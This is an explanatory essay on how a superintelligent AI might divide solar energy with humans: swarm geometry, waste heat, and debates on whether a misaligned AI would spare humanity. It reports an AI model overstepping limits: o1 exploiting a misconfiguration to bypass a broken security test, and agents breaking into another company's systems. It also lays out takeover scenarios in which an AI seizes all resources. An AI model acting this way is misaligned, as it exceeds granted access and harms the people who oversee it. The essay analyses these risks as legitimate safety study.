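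where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The radiation left over from the Big Bang, which fills all of space, is at 2.7 kelvin. A computer that could release its heat directly into it would get about 110 times as many erasures from each joule.

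A reversible computer avoids most of this energy use. It keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs every step backwards, so it erases nothing. Sandberg and colleagues point out that it would still make occasional errors, and that correcting them means erasing bits. A civilisation would eventually run out of energy for this, so it would want to wait until each joule allows the most erasures. The expansion of the universe cools the background radiation, and after about 1.4 trillion years the temperature will settle near 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. A joule would then be enough for 10^30 times as many erasures as it is now. Earth's mass-energy alone, used at that point, would support more computation than the entire observable universe could today. Sandberg and colleagues suggest this as a reason why astronomers see no aliens, who may be aestivating, which means sleeping through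 the hot season.

In practice the gain would be smaller, because at the lowest temperature a computer spread over a whole supercluster of galaxies would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. The paper's more realistic case uses a temperature of 10^-8 kelvin, which the cosmic background will reach in about 270 billion years. Each joule would then support about 270 million times as much computation as it does now. If humans used 1 percent of a store of energy today and an AI waited until then to use the other 99 percent, humans would get only about one part in 27 billion of the total computation.

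In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Bennett, Hanson and Riedel reject this reasoning. They argue that the resource a computer uses up is negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy is below the maximum possible at its energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the date or background temperature.

Bennett and colleagues' main example has two bodies at different temperatures. Heat flowing from the hot body to the cold one drives an engine, and the engine powers a device that clears the computer's memory and moves the entropy into the cold body. This can go on until the two temperatures are equal. No heat enters the background radiation, so its temperature makes no difference. Bennett and colleagues say that the original argument overlooked this because it assumed a store that could supply energy but not absorb entropy.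 The present universe is full of hot and cold matter that can do both.

They agree that waiting pays eventually, once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought all of it to one temperature. It can then get work only from the difference between its matter, at temperature T_R, and the background, at T. If the matter has a constant heat capacity C, the number of bits it can erase is at most

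N = (C / k ln 2) (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

With the matter at 300 kelvin and the background at 3 kelvin, the second bracket equals about 94. If the civilisation waits until the background has cooled to 1.5 kelvin, the bracket equals about 194, so waiting roughly doubles the result. A civilisation that uses up the temperature difference at 3 kelvin and then exploits each small drop in the background temperature as it happens gains almost nothing more, because the yield from a small drop is proportional to the square of the drop.

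Bennett and colleagues have the stronger argument about the present, since nobody has brought the universe to one temperature. They are less sure about the far future. Their model leaves out the limits of insulation and the slow exchange of heat with ever thinner radiation, and they say that a fuller model might remove even the late advantage of waiting. If they are right, humans who used their share early would not fall behind in the way that the aestivation argument implies. But their reply also gives reason to worry about how much an AI would take. A civilisation can delay the point at which waiting becomes useful by taking in more matter, so the cooling of the universe gives it an extra reason to control everything it can, even matter with no usable energy left.

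None of this matters much to people who want warmth, light and food on a planet, because they need the energy now. Joules are a poor unit on either account for people who want to run minds into the distant future. Such people would need a right to store their share, and an agreement that counted negentropy or at least stated the temperature at which energy must arrive.

### One percent under four definitions

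Suppose an AI has promised humans "1 percent of the Sun". Its swarm of solar collectors catches a tenth of the Sun's light and turns a third of that into useful power. The table shows how much the AI would have to provide under four definitions of the promise. It spreads the Sun's mass-energy evenly over the next 5 billion years, during which the Sun will shine much as it does now.

| What humans receive 1 percent of | Amount owed, in watts | Multiple of the sunlight Earth intercepts |
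|---|---|---|
| Light the Sun emits | 3.8 × 10^24 | about 22 million |
| Light the AI captures | 3.8 × 10^23 | about 2.2 million |
| Useful power from the captured light | 1.3 × 10^23 | about 750,000 |
| The Sun's mass-energy | 1.1 × 10^28 | about 65 billion |

If the AI supplied 1.3 × 10^23 watts of electricity, it would exactly meet the definition based on useful power. It would supply a third of the power due under the definition based on captured light, a thirtieth of that due under emitted light, and about one part in 90,000 of that due under mass-energy. The AI could reply that 1 percent of the captured light yields this much electricity after conversion, so humans had received their share of the light in another form. Whether that reply is fair depends on who had agreed to bear the conversion losses.

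Under any of the three definitions based on light or useful power, humans would get hundreds of thousands of times as much energy as reaches Earth now. If one of these definitions were mistaken for another, humanity would lose most of its share but would not die out as a result, provided that Earth also kept its own sunlight.

The mass-energy definition is harder to satisfy with power, because the required 1.1 × 10^28 watts is about 30 times the Sun's entire output. The AI could give humans all of the Sun's light for 5 billion years and still not meet the definition. It could instead meet it at once by giving them 1 percent of the Sun's matter, mostly hydrogen with about ten times the mass of Jupiter, without supplying any light or electricity.

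## The smallest share: keeping Earth's sunlight

An AI could promise humans far less than 1 percent of the Sun and still leave them a living planet, as long as the light that reaches Earth today kept coming. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius R_E of 6,371 kilometres at a distance D of 149.6 million kilometres. Its share of the sunlight is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere with radius D:

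πR_E² / 4πD² = (R_E / 2D)² = 4.5 × 10^-10.

The figure is well known from *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superintelligence. He uses it as the fraction of its solar energy that a superintelligence would give up by leaving a hole in its swarm of solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth.

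The figure is correct for the light Earth receives, but the hole would have to be much bigger, because sunlight comes from a disc 109 times as wide as Earth.

### The size of the gap

Every place on Earth's day side receives light from the whole face of the Sun. The rays that reach Earth therefore form a bundle as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other, and the swarm has to stay out of all of it. At a distance r from the Sun's centre, the bundle has the radius

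a = R_S(1 − r/D) + R_E(r/D),

where R_S is the Sun's radius, 696,000 kilometres. The figures that follow come from this simple geometry, not from a published swarm design.

Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would orbit at Mercury's distance, 57.9 million kilometres from the Sun. The first term is then about 427,000 kilometres and the second about 2,500, so the gap needs a radius of about 430,000 kilometres, more than the distance from Earth to the Moon. The gap's share of the sphere is (a/2r)² = 1.4 × 10^-5, about 30,000 times the familiar figure.

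A hole with 4.5 × 10^-10 of the sphere's area would have a radius of about 2,500 kilometres. Only a tiny patch of the Sun would be visible from Earth through it, so Earth would get about one thirty-thousandth of its normal sunlight. Noon would be about as dim as half an hour after sunset.

The gap shrinks as the swarm moves closer to Earth. The last column of the table gives the size of a permanent band around the swarm that would let light through to Earth all year without moving.

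| Distance of the swarm from the Sun | Radius of the gap | Share of the sphere, moving gap | Share of the sphere, permanent band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million km | 627,000 km | 4.4 × 10^-4 | 4.2% |
| 58 million km (Mercury) | 429,000 km | 1.4 × 10^-5 | 0.7% |
| 108 million km (Venus) | 198,000 km | 8.4 × 10^-7 | 0.2% |
| 148 million km (just inside Earth's orbit) | 13,300 km | 2 × 10^-9 | 0.009% |

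A gap at Mercury's distance would let through 5.3 × 10^21 watts, but only 1.7 × 10^17 watts of that would reach Earth. Collectors farther out could catch the rest. The builder would therefore lose between 4.5 × 10^-10 and 1.4 × 10^-5 of the Sun's output, depending on how much of the remaining light the collectors recover.

Recovering nearly all of it would take a lot of material. At Earth's distance, the light would cover a patch about 2.2 million kilometres in radius that moved around the Sun with Earth. A ring of collectors just outside Earth's orbit, wide enough to catch the patch all year, would need about a tenth as much area as the whole swarm at Mercury's distance and would add only about a thousandth of 1 percent to the power collected. Collectors that kept pace with Earth could do the same job with much less area, but they would need constant steering. A builder short of material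 might accept the larger loss.

Mirrors could also bring sunlight to Earth. A reader of *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, a forum question about how Earth would fare if a mildly kind AI built a swarm, suggested that such an AI could redirect sunlight to Earth while giving up little. No arrangement of mirrors and lenses can make sunlight look brighter than the Sun's own surface, so to replace the Sun fully, the mirrors would together have to fill at least as much of Earth's sky as the Sun does now. Mirrors near Earth would need far less area to do this than mirrors at Mercury's distance.

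### Keeping the gap open

A gap at Mercury's distance would have to move at about 11.5 kilometres a second to keep up with Earth. The permanent band does not have to move. If the Sun were a point, the band would take up 4 × 10^-5 of the sphere, a figure that has appeared in online discussion of the problem. The real band has to be as wide as the gap, about 860,000 kilometres, so it takes up about 0.7 percent of the sphere, more than 170 times the estimate for a point.

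Collectors on ordinary orbits cannot stay out of the band. The plane of every orbit around the Sun passes through the Sun's centre, so a collector either stays in the plane of Earth's orbit or crosses it twice on each circuit. At Mercury's distance a circuit takes 88 days, so a collector on a tilted orbit crosses the plane every 44 days.

The simplest answer is to let the collectors cross but turn them edge-on to the Sun, so that they cast almost no shadow. A collector crossing the middle of the moving gap would have to stay edge-on for about five hours. Few collectors would be in the gap at any one time, and on average each would lose about seven minutes of sunlight a year. If collectors instead turned edge-on everywhere in the band, regardless of Earth's position, they would lose 0.7 percent of their output. To avoid that larger loss, each collector would have to track Earth's position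 and turn at the right moment.

Timing the orbits could replace some of this turning. A collector about 59.4 million kilometres from the Sun, slightly farther out than Mercury's average distance, would orbit exactly four times a year. It would return to the same position each time Earth did, so if it missed the gap in the first year, it would miss it every year. The builder could leave out collectors at positions that led into the gap, about 3 percent of the total if the orbits were tilted equally in all directions. The pull of the planets and the pressure of sunlight would gradually disrupt the pattern, so the collectors would still need small corrections.

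A third method uses sheets that hover instead of orbiting. Sunlight pushes on whatever it strikes, so a light enough sheet could stay in one place, with the push of the light balancing the Sun's gravity. Envisioning's *Dyson sphere* uses the name "Dyson bubble" for a design with solar sails that hold their positions. Such sheets could stay on either side of the band without entering it.

The force of the light and the pull of gravity both weaken with the square of the distance, so the same sheet could hover at any distance from the Sun. The balance requires a mass per unit area of

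L / (2πcGM) = 1.5 grams per square metre,

where L is the solar luminosity, c the speed of light, G the gravitational constant and M the Sun's mass. This is for a perfect mirror that faces the Sun. A sheet that absorbs the light gets half the push and can weigh only half as much. An iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, the thickness that Armstrong and Sandberg expected for their mirrors, would weigh about 8 grams per square metre before anyone added struts or machinery. A hovering swarm would therefore need much lighter collectors than theirs.

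Whatever the method, someone has to maintain the gap for as long as the swarm exists. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), which discusses a paper by the astronomer Brian Lacki, explains that a swarm needs continuous upkeep and that collisions can begin once the guidance systems fail. Even before they collided, dead collectors would block some of Earth's sunlight because they could no longer turn edge-on. If 1 percent of a complete swarm failed and tumbled at random, they would block about half a percent of it. Collisions could make this worse by grinding the collectors down, since metal dust blocks more light than a metal sheet of the same mass.

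A single builder could plan for all this. But *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) suggests that a swarm might grow without central planning, as many independent groups add collectors to meet their own needs. In that case, an agreement with one AI would not be enough to protect Earth's sunlight, because other groups' collectors could drift across the gap.

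Earth would not necessarily go completely dark if nobody kept a gap open. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) considers a swarm of many small collectors on random orbits that avoid collisions but not one another's shadows. Such a swarm would catch this fraction of the Sun's light:

1 − e^(−τ), with τ = A / 4πR²,

where A is the collectors' total area and R their typical distance from the Sun. If A equals the area of the whole sphere, as in the Mercury design, the collectors catch 63 percent of the light and 37 percent slips between them. With three times as much area, only 5 percent gets through. If the orbits are tilted equally in all directions, Earth would on average lose the same proportion of its sunlight as everywhere else outside the swarm. A swarm that caught 1 percent of the Sun's output would already break a promise to keep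 Earth's sunlight at its present level.

### Heat from the rest of the swarm

Even a perfect gap would not keep Earth's climate as it is. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* pointed out that Earth would get its normal sunlight through the gap and, by default, a similar amount of infrared from the swarm. If a complete swarm used all its energy where it collected it, this infrared would roughly double the power Earth receives and raise its average surface temperature to about 70 degrees Celsius.

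The warming would begin long before the swarm was complete. An inner swarm that caught 4 percent of the Sun's light would send Earth about 54 watts of infrared per square metre. If a gap in the swarm let through all of Earth's sunlight, this infrared would warm the surface by 3 or 4 degrees. Without a gap, Earth would lose 4 percent of its sunlight and gain about as much power in infrared, so most of the warming would cancel out. Leaving a gap without dealing with the waste heat would thus make Earth hotter than leaving no gap at all.

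The commenter suggested directing the infrared away from Earth or putting a shield above the planet, and thought that neither would take much more of the AI's resources. This is right about energy, since only 4.5 × 10^-10 of the waste heat is heading for Earth. But nearly a third of a complete shell of collectors at Mercury's distance would be in view from Earth, and every collector in that third would have to avoid radiating toward Earth, whose direction constantly changes.

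A shield would not require changing the collectors, but it would have to be large. The swarm would cover a disc about 45 degrees across in Earth's sky, some 85 times as wide as the Sun. The shield could sit about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth on the sunward side, where an object can keep pace with the planet. It would need a radius of about 640,000 kilometres there and would have to reflect infrared while letting sunlight through. The shield's area would be only about one part in 33,000 of the swarm's, so a builder that could make the swarm could probably supply the material. However, nobody has built such a filter at anything near this scale.

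A swarm outside Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but it would surround Earth with warm surfaces. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) calculates how a sphere of solar cells would affect Earth. Solar cells lose efficiency as they heat up, so the sphere's distance from the Sun affects them as well as Earth. At Earth's distance, the sphere would run at about 400 kelvin and could turn at most 25 percent of the light into electricity, according to pv magazine. Smaller spheres would either get too hot for their cells or take too much of Earth's sunlight. A complete sphere outside Earth's orbit would let the cells work well but would raise Earth's temperature by 140 degrees, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

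As a compromise, Peters proposes a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, beyond the orbit of Mars. It would cover 22 percent of the sphere at that distance and supply 1.56 × 10^25 watts of electricity, about 4 percent of the Sun's output. Earth would warm by less than 3 degrees. The swarm would need 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon. That is about two-fifths of Mercury's mass, and Mercury is mostly metal, so it could not supply the silicon alone.

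The result depends on which way the panels shed their heat. In the proposed design, a black outer layer helps radiate it away from the Sun, and so away from Earth. If both faces radiated equally, a simple energy balance suggests that Earth would warm by about 8 degrees instead of less than 3. Peters concludes that only a sphere beyond Earth's orbit could keep its solar cells cool enough and let life on Earth continue, and that even then people would need some way to control the planet's temperature. The first part of this conclusion applies to solar cells, so an inner swarm that ran heat engines could in principle also spare Earth if it reliably left a gap for Earth's sunlight and directed its waste heat elsewhere.

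Earth would keep all its sunlight inside both Peters's partial swarm and the complete sphere, but heat from the complete sphere would make Earth uninhabitable. A promise about sunlight therefore needs to limit added heat as well as guarantee a minimum amount of sunlight. Keeping the warming below about 0.7 degrees would mean limiting absorbed infrared to about 2.4 watts per square metre, averaged over Earth's whole surface.

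### Sunlight or bare survival

A much lower minimum would be enough to keep human bodies running. A person uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, which MIRI's essay mentions as a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that cared about humans could sustain them even if the solar system were small. But a promise of 800 gigawatts would set aside only about 1/200,000 as much power as a promise of Earth's sunlight, and it would protect much less.

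The 800 gigawatts is the energy that human bodies take from food, and growing that food takes much more. If crops turned 1 percent of the light they received into food, a generous assumption for whole fields, they would need about 8 × 10^13 watts of light to feed 8 billion people, four times humanity's present energy use. Lamps, pumps and heating would add to the total.

| Floor | Power in watts | Share of the Sun's output | What it could keep alive |
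|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used by human bodies | 8 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^-15 | 8 billion people, if someone else makes their food |
| Light for food crops | 8 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^-13 | People and their crops, under lamps |
| Earth's present sunlight | 1.7 × 10^17 | 4.5 × 10^-10 | The existing biosphere, if the added heat stays low |

Another reader of *The Sun is big* asked whether life under a complete swarm would be as bad as it sounds. The swarm's infrared would warm Earth a little, and people could heat sealed habitats with waste heat from machines. Nuclear and geothermal power might support a civilisation for millions of years, and an orbiting fusion reactor might replace the Sun as a source of light.

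Some of this is plausible for people, but not for most other life. Earth's interior releases about 4.7 × 10^13 watts of heat, roughly twice what humans use now but less than the light their crops would need. It is also less than a three-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Nuclear power could supply more, at least for a while. The ground temperature under an infrared sky is uncertain, because water vapour and carbon dioxide would absorb much of the radiation high in the air. If the swarm directed its waste heat away from Earth, the surface would freeze within months and the oceans more slowly.

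Forests, plankton and nearly all wild animals would die in the dark at any temperature, because their food begins with photosynthesis. Some microbes, such as those that live on chemicals from sea-floor hot springs, could survive longer. People who relied on the 800-gigawatt floor would have to live in sealed buildings.

The sunlight floor would preserve much more: plants, weather, rivers and the food chains that depend on them. But it would not protect the ground the light falls on. An AI could cover the continents with machines without changing the reading on a light meter above the atmosphere. To keep the forests alive, the promise would also have to cover the land and the light that reaches it.

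## Whether a tiny price means the share would be left

Leaving Earth its sunlight would cost the builder of a swarm between 4.5 × 10^-10 and 1.4 × 10^-5 of the Sun's output. Many people conclude from such numbers that a superintelligence would leave humans alone. Written out in full, their argument runs:

1. Humanity's share is a tiny part of the AI's resources.
2. An agent pays a tiny price for anything it values even slightly.
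3. The AI values human survival at least slightly.
4. Therefore the AI leaves the share.

A little algebra shows what the argument needs. Let everything the AI could do with all its resources be worth 1 to it. Let f be the fraction it gives up by leaving the share, and let k be the value it places on human survival, in the same units. If the AI values every unit of resources equally, it leaves the share when

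k > f.

If k is a billionth, a price of a trillionth is a bargain. If k is zero, any price is too high.

### What the Arnault comparison refutes

Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* in 2024 to answer "effective accelerationists", who want AI developed quickly, and who leave out the premise about the AI's values. A common claim among them is that a superintelligence will ignore Earth because the solar system is so large. His counterexample is Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune he put at $170 billion. Earth receives 4.54 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, and the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77.18. Arnault would never miss that amount, but he wouldn't necessarily give it away.

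Yudkowsky claimed that a powerful mind will not, by default, give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal it does not have. He did not mean that Arnault never does any good. Random generosity would not help much either. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on arbitrary things, his money would run out after about 2.2 billion of them. Far more things than that cost $77, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

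The comparison is therefore right for the case where k is zero, but it does not show how likely that case is. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that cared about humans would keep them alive. He also believes nobody knows how to make an AI care, but treats that as a separate and longer argument.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, had earlier made a similar case in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post about an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity. He points out that the biosphere is a store of energy. Burning every living thing on Earth would release only roughly 2 × 10^22 joules, which the Sun emits in about 50 millionths of a second. But an indifferent AI can take the biosphere's energy as well as the Sun's, provided that harvesting the biosphere yields more energy than it uses.

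Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. Those that remain are kept largely because some people enjoy having them. An AI that enjoyed having humans around would spare them too, but Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

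### How little caring would be enough

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares had skipped the main question, which is whether the AI would have even a very weak preference for or against humans. Christiano guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Even a very weak preference would matter more than a gain that small, so predicting what the AI would do depends on whether it has one.

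A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano observed that people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on not killing strangers, on treating fictional characters well, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He thought most minds would have similarly messy preferences, and he knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that made complete indifference nearly certain.

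Christiano developed this view in a longer exchange with Soares. By "kindness" he meant caring whether weak agents that already exist get what they want. He estimated that humans devote well over a millionth of their resources to this. He thought Soares and Yudkowsky seemed about 90 percent confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. He found that confidence strange, because humans, the only intelligent species we know, are at least a million times kinder than that.

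One reply is that human kindness is an evolutionary accident, a side effect of caring for children and trading favours. Christiano answered that training could produce accidents of its own, since developers reward AIs for treating people well and train them to imitate humans, many of whom are kind. Evolution and training would also do little to remove kindness that uses only a trillionth of an agent's resources. He took more seriously the counterargument that training might eventually remove an AI's kindness because developers go on training it as it becomes clever, whereas evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever. But he thought this would happen only if kindness made the AI perform worse in training.

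Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thinks it is at least somewhat likely that an AI with the wrong goals would use between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources for what existing humans want. The share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth falls within that range. The table shows what each share would provide if the AI held only the Sun's output.

| Part spent on humans | Power in watts | Compared with Earth's sunlight |
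|---|---|---|
| A millionth | 3.8 × 10^20 | about 2,200 times as much |
| A billionth | 3.8 × 10^17 | about twice as much |
| A trillionth | 3.8 × 10^14 | about 1/450 |

A trillionth of the Sun's output would grow food for everyone under lamps, but would leave the forests and oceans in the dark. The AI would have to control, or confidently expect to control, the output of about 450 stars like the Sun before a trillionth of it matched the sunlight Earth receives. Christiano similarly thought that an AI with a trillionth of kindness might store people's minds instead of keeping them alive, but that with a billionth, humans need not die at all.

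Soares questioned whether humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If $5 would give every fish what it wanted, he might pay. But he would not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship, because he would like that better. An AI might likewise care about something close to humans and use the share to make an improved version. In the algebra above, k must then exceed both f and the value the AI places on the next best use of the share. Making the share smaller doesn't help, because both uses need the same amount.

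Soares also argued that there are many ways to satisfy someone's preferences. For example, an AI might grant wishes, and only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. Christiano thought this made helping sound harder than it is, because people who want to help a weaker species can ask it what it wants and leave it alive if it says it doesn't want to be killed. Soares partly conceded, and came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep humans and change them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them.

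Another participant asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness would not also have a trillionth of some uglier human trait, such as enjoying power over others or the suffering of its enemies. Christiano agreed that an AI might want things for humans that they would hate. He expected training to give an AI less reason for spite than evolution gave humans, because spite would rarely benefit it.

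The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that an AI with no concern for humans would have no reason to leave them even a small share. Soares accepts that if an AI used a trillionth of its resources on existing people in exactly the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50 percent, mostly because of fighting during the takeover, conflict between AIs, or an AI that has its own plans for Earth. Greenblatt first put the chance that a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals would kill more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent, then later lowered it to about 20 percent. He still called it "totally insane" to depend on the AI's restraint.

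The remaining disagreement is about how often AIs would care about humans in a useful way if nobody had succeeded in giving them the right goals. Christiano's evidence comes from a single species, while Soares relies on the many ways caring could miss what humans want. Christiano's case makes it hard to be nearly certain that k is zero, but it is much weaker support for the belief that an AI would care about the people now alive, in a form they would accept, and strongly enough to leave them their sunlight.

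### Whether the AI would want everything

By leaving humanity its share, the AI gives something up only if it has another use for those resources. An AI with satiable goals, which a limited amount of resources can fulfil completely, might never build a full swarm.

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, describes such an AI with a model in which the strong take what they want from the weak. The AI's satisfaction depends on how many resources it holds, and the total available is X. Gans shows that if the AI is stronger than every human and would still gain from more resources even when it held X, it takes everything. If less than X fully satisfies it, some resources are left over. The model does not determine which ones, so an AI satisfied with 1 percent of the Sun's output could still use Earth as material for its collectors.

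Better technology can also lead an AI with a modest goal to use more resources. An AI that makes paperclips from metal has no use for forests until it learns to make them from wood. In Gans's model, the AI can invest in such knowledge as long as each unit invested yields more than one new unit of usable resources. Gans also repeats Bostrom's warning that an AI that must make exactly a million paperclips might turn everything within reach into computers to check its count, because it could never be completely sure the count was right.

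Gans then gives a reason for an AI to restrain itself. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building specialists, and that to gain power it would need one that specializes in gaining power. That specialist would keep everything it took and use it to gain still more. The paperclip-making AI would foresee this and never switch the specialist on. But the argument fails if a superintelligence can build assistants that reliably share its goals, and it would have a strong reason to learn how.

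Yudkowsky gives several reasons why satiable goals are unlikely to save anyone. The simplest is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that easygoing AIs are less useful for hard problems such as curing cancer, so companies that want to sell solutions will keep training AIs to be more persistent.

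His example of persistence is o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test system. The model searched the network, found that a misconfiguration gave it access to the software that ran the test programs, and tried to repair the broken one. When that failed, it started a new copy with an instruction to print the hidden text. OpenAI noted that its wider systems did not rely for their security on the part that o1 got past.

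Nobody had taught o1 this trick. Yudkowsky says training had rewarded it for reasoning its way to correct answers, and so for noticing errors and trying other approaches. He compares it to a chess program that fights for every pawn without any feeling about pawns. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a much more serious case: OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a security test. Such cases show that AIs can go to great lengths to complete a task, but they are weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources, since o1 needed only one piece of text.

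Yudkowsky also argues that an easygoing AI might not stay easygoing. An AI that accepts any plan good enough to meet its goal might build a tireless successor, since that would meet the goal, though other plans would too. He adds that training is likely to give an AI a jumble of goals, and that only one of them has to be insatiable for the AI to want the whole Sun.

An AI can also fall between these cases, always wanting more resources but valuing each addition less than the last. The payment scheme in *Risk-Averse AIs* depends on training AIs to have such preferences. Such an AI would lose almost nothing it values by giving up Earth's sunlight, so even the slightest concern for humans would be enough for it to leave them the light. Without any such concern, it would take the light if doing so had no downside.

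### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living

Humans might not need the AI to care about them if they had something to sell. People who expect such trade often cite comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each of which wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

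| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To make 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To end up with 30 of each by trading | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but it gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. In this example, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs. If Freedonia then trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country has 30 buns and 30 hot dogs, with less work than if it had made them all itself.

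The principle compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both countries keep their land and their workers stay alive. It does not show that trading is better than taking. Yudkowsky's example is the European conquest of the Americas, where Europeans did not always gain more by trading with Native Americans than by seizing their land.

The principle also doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live. The crops that feed one person need about 10,000 watts of light. Suppose a machine could do that person's work using 500 watts of light. The AI would then never offer more than 500 watts for the work, a twentieth of what the worker needs for food. The worker would be better off taking the job than refusing it, but would starve either way. The same thing happened to horses, whose work was still worth something after the car arrived, but often less than the cost of their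 hay.

Yudkowsky says Arnault will pay $77 for a biscuit only if he values it at $77 and can't get one for less elsewhere. Soares goes further, arguing that a sufficiently capable AI could take its human trading partners apart and use their atoms to build better partners.

### Taxing humans instead of robbing them

Thompson (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He considers a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which humans own and produce. If governments can punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If they can't, but several AIs control different territories, humans can move away from the greediest one, so each AI has a reason to take less.

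The harder case has one AI and no escape. Let S be what the AI gains by taking everything at once, and s the smaller amount it can take in each later period, when humans have little reason to produce. Let T be what it gets in every period if it taxes humans and leaves them enough to keep working. The AI values a gain in the next period at a fraction δ of the same gain now. It prefers taxing when

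δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 20 and s is 5, the AI taxes when δ is at least 0.84. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet this threshold easily, because a digital mind with backups could live for a very long time. He therefore warns that AIs designed to care only about the near future, which some researchers consider safer, might treat humans worse. He also argues that a patient slave owner would provide food, healthcare and education if they increased output.

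In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Humans can then limit production to what they need to live on until the AI pays them in advance, because it cannot steal zinc that does not yet exist. The AI pays if the zinc it would get later, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much to it as ignoring humans. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, humans have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient.

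Thompson's model also requires T to be larger than s, meaning that the AI must get more from taxing living humans than from using their world after robbing them. He defends this with comparative advantage, arguing that a superintelligence has better uses for its computing power than making zinc. But it could build simple machines to make the zinc. If machines on the land that humans now occupy produced 30 in every period, T would still be 20 and s would be 30, and the AI would gain more by taking everything, however patient it was.

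The threat to stop working is similarly limited, because humans can withhold zinc they have not yet mined but not sunlight, which arrives whether they work or not. Thompson also discusses an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that humans could bribe it to stop, but such an AI may not want anything they have. His argument works best for a period when human labour is still worth more to the AI than the space and energy humans use.

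### Ten planets for sparing one

Humans who have nothing to offer an AI now might be able to promise it something from a future in which they did better. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) suggests that if humanity one day builds a superintelligence that shares its values and settles a large part of the universe, it should run many simulations of societies that are about to build general AI. The simulations should be detailed enough that a young AI inside could not tell them from reality. An AI that takes over a simulated world and spares the people in it would receive ten real planets from the simulators, while one that harms them would receive at most a computer to run on.

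An AI that takes over our world would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Let q be the probability it gives to this. By sparing humans, it gains ten planets if the world is simulated and loses one, Earth, if the world is real. An AI that values every planet equally should spare them when

10q > 1 − q,

which means when q is more than one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

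Before the AI becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real, it must also change its own code so that it will never harm humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. Otherwise it could wait, find out, and then kill everyone. Matolcsi would give the AI less for each person killed during the takeover, but would still give two planets to an AI that permanently left some people alive and free. He would give as many as ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants did not object to.

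Matolcsi lists several ways his plan could fail. The AI might dismiss the idea of simulators, or suspect that others with different wishes were running the simulation. It might have goals too horrible to reward. It might also kill large numbers of people to be sure of winning, since the chance to take over the universe is worth far more than ten planets. Sparing Earth might also mean giving up more than one planet, because it could delay the AI's expansion.

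Soares replied that the simulations add nothing, and that the offer is a trade between possible worlds. Humans in the worlds where things go well give up resources so that humans survive in the worlds where they do not. Philosophers call this acausal trade, because the parties never communicate and each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. Running more simulations does not reduce what humans must give up, since they must give again for each simulation that ends well. If humans succeed in a fraction p of worlds, they must give up more than (1 − p)/p planets for each planet they save.

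| Fraction of worlds where humans succeed | Planets owed for each planet saved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
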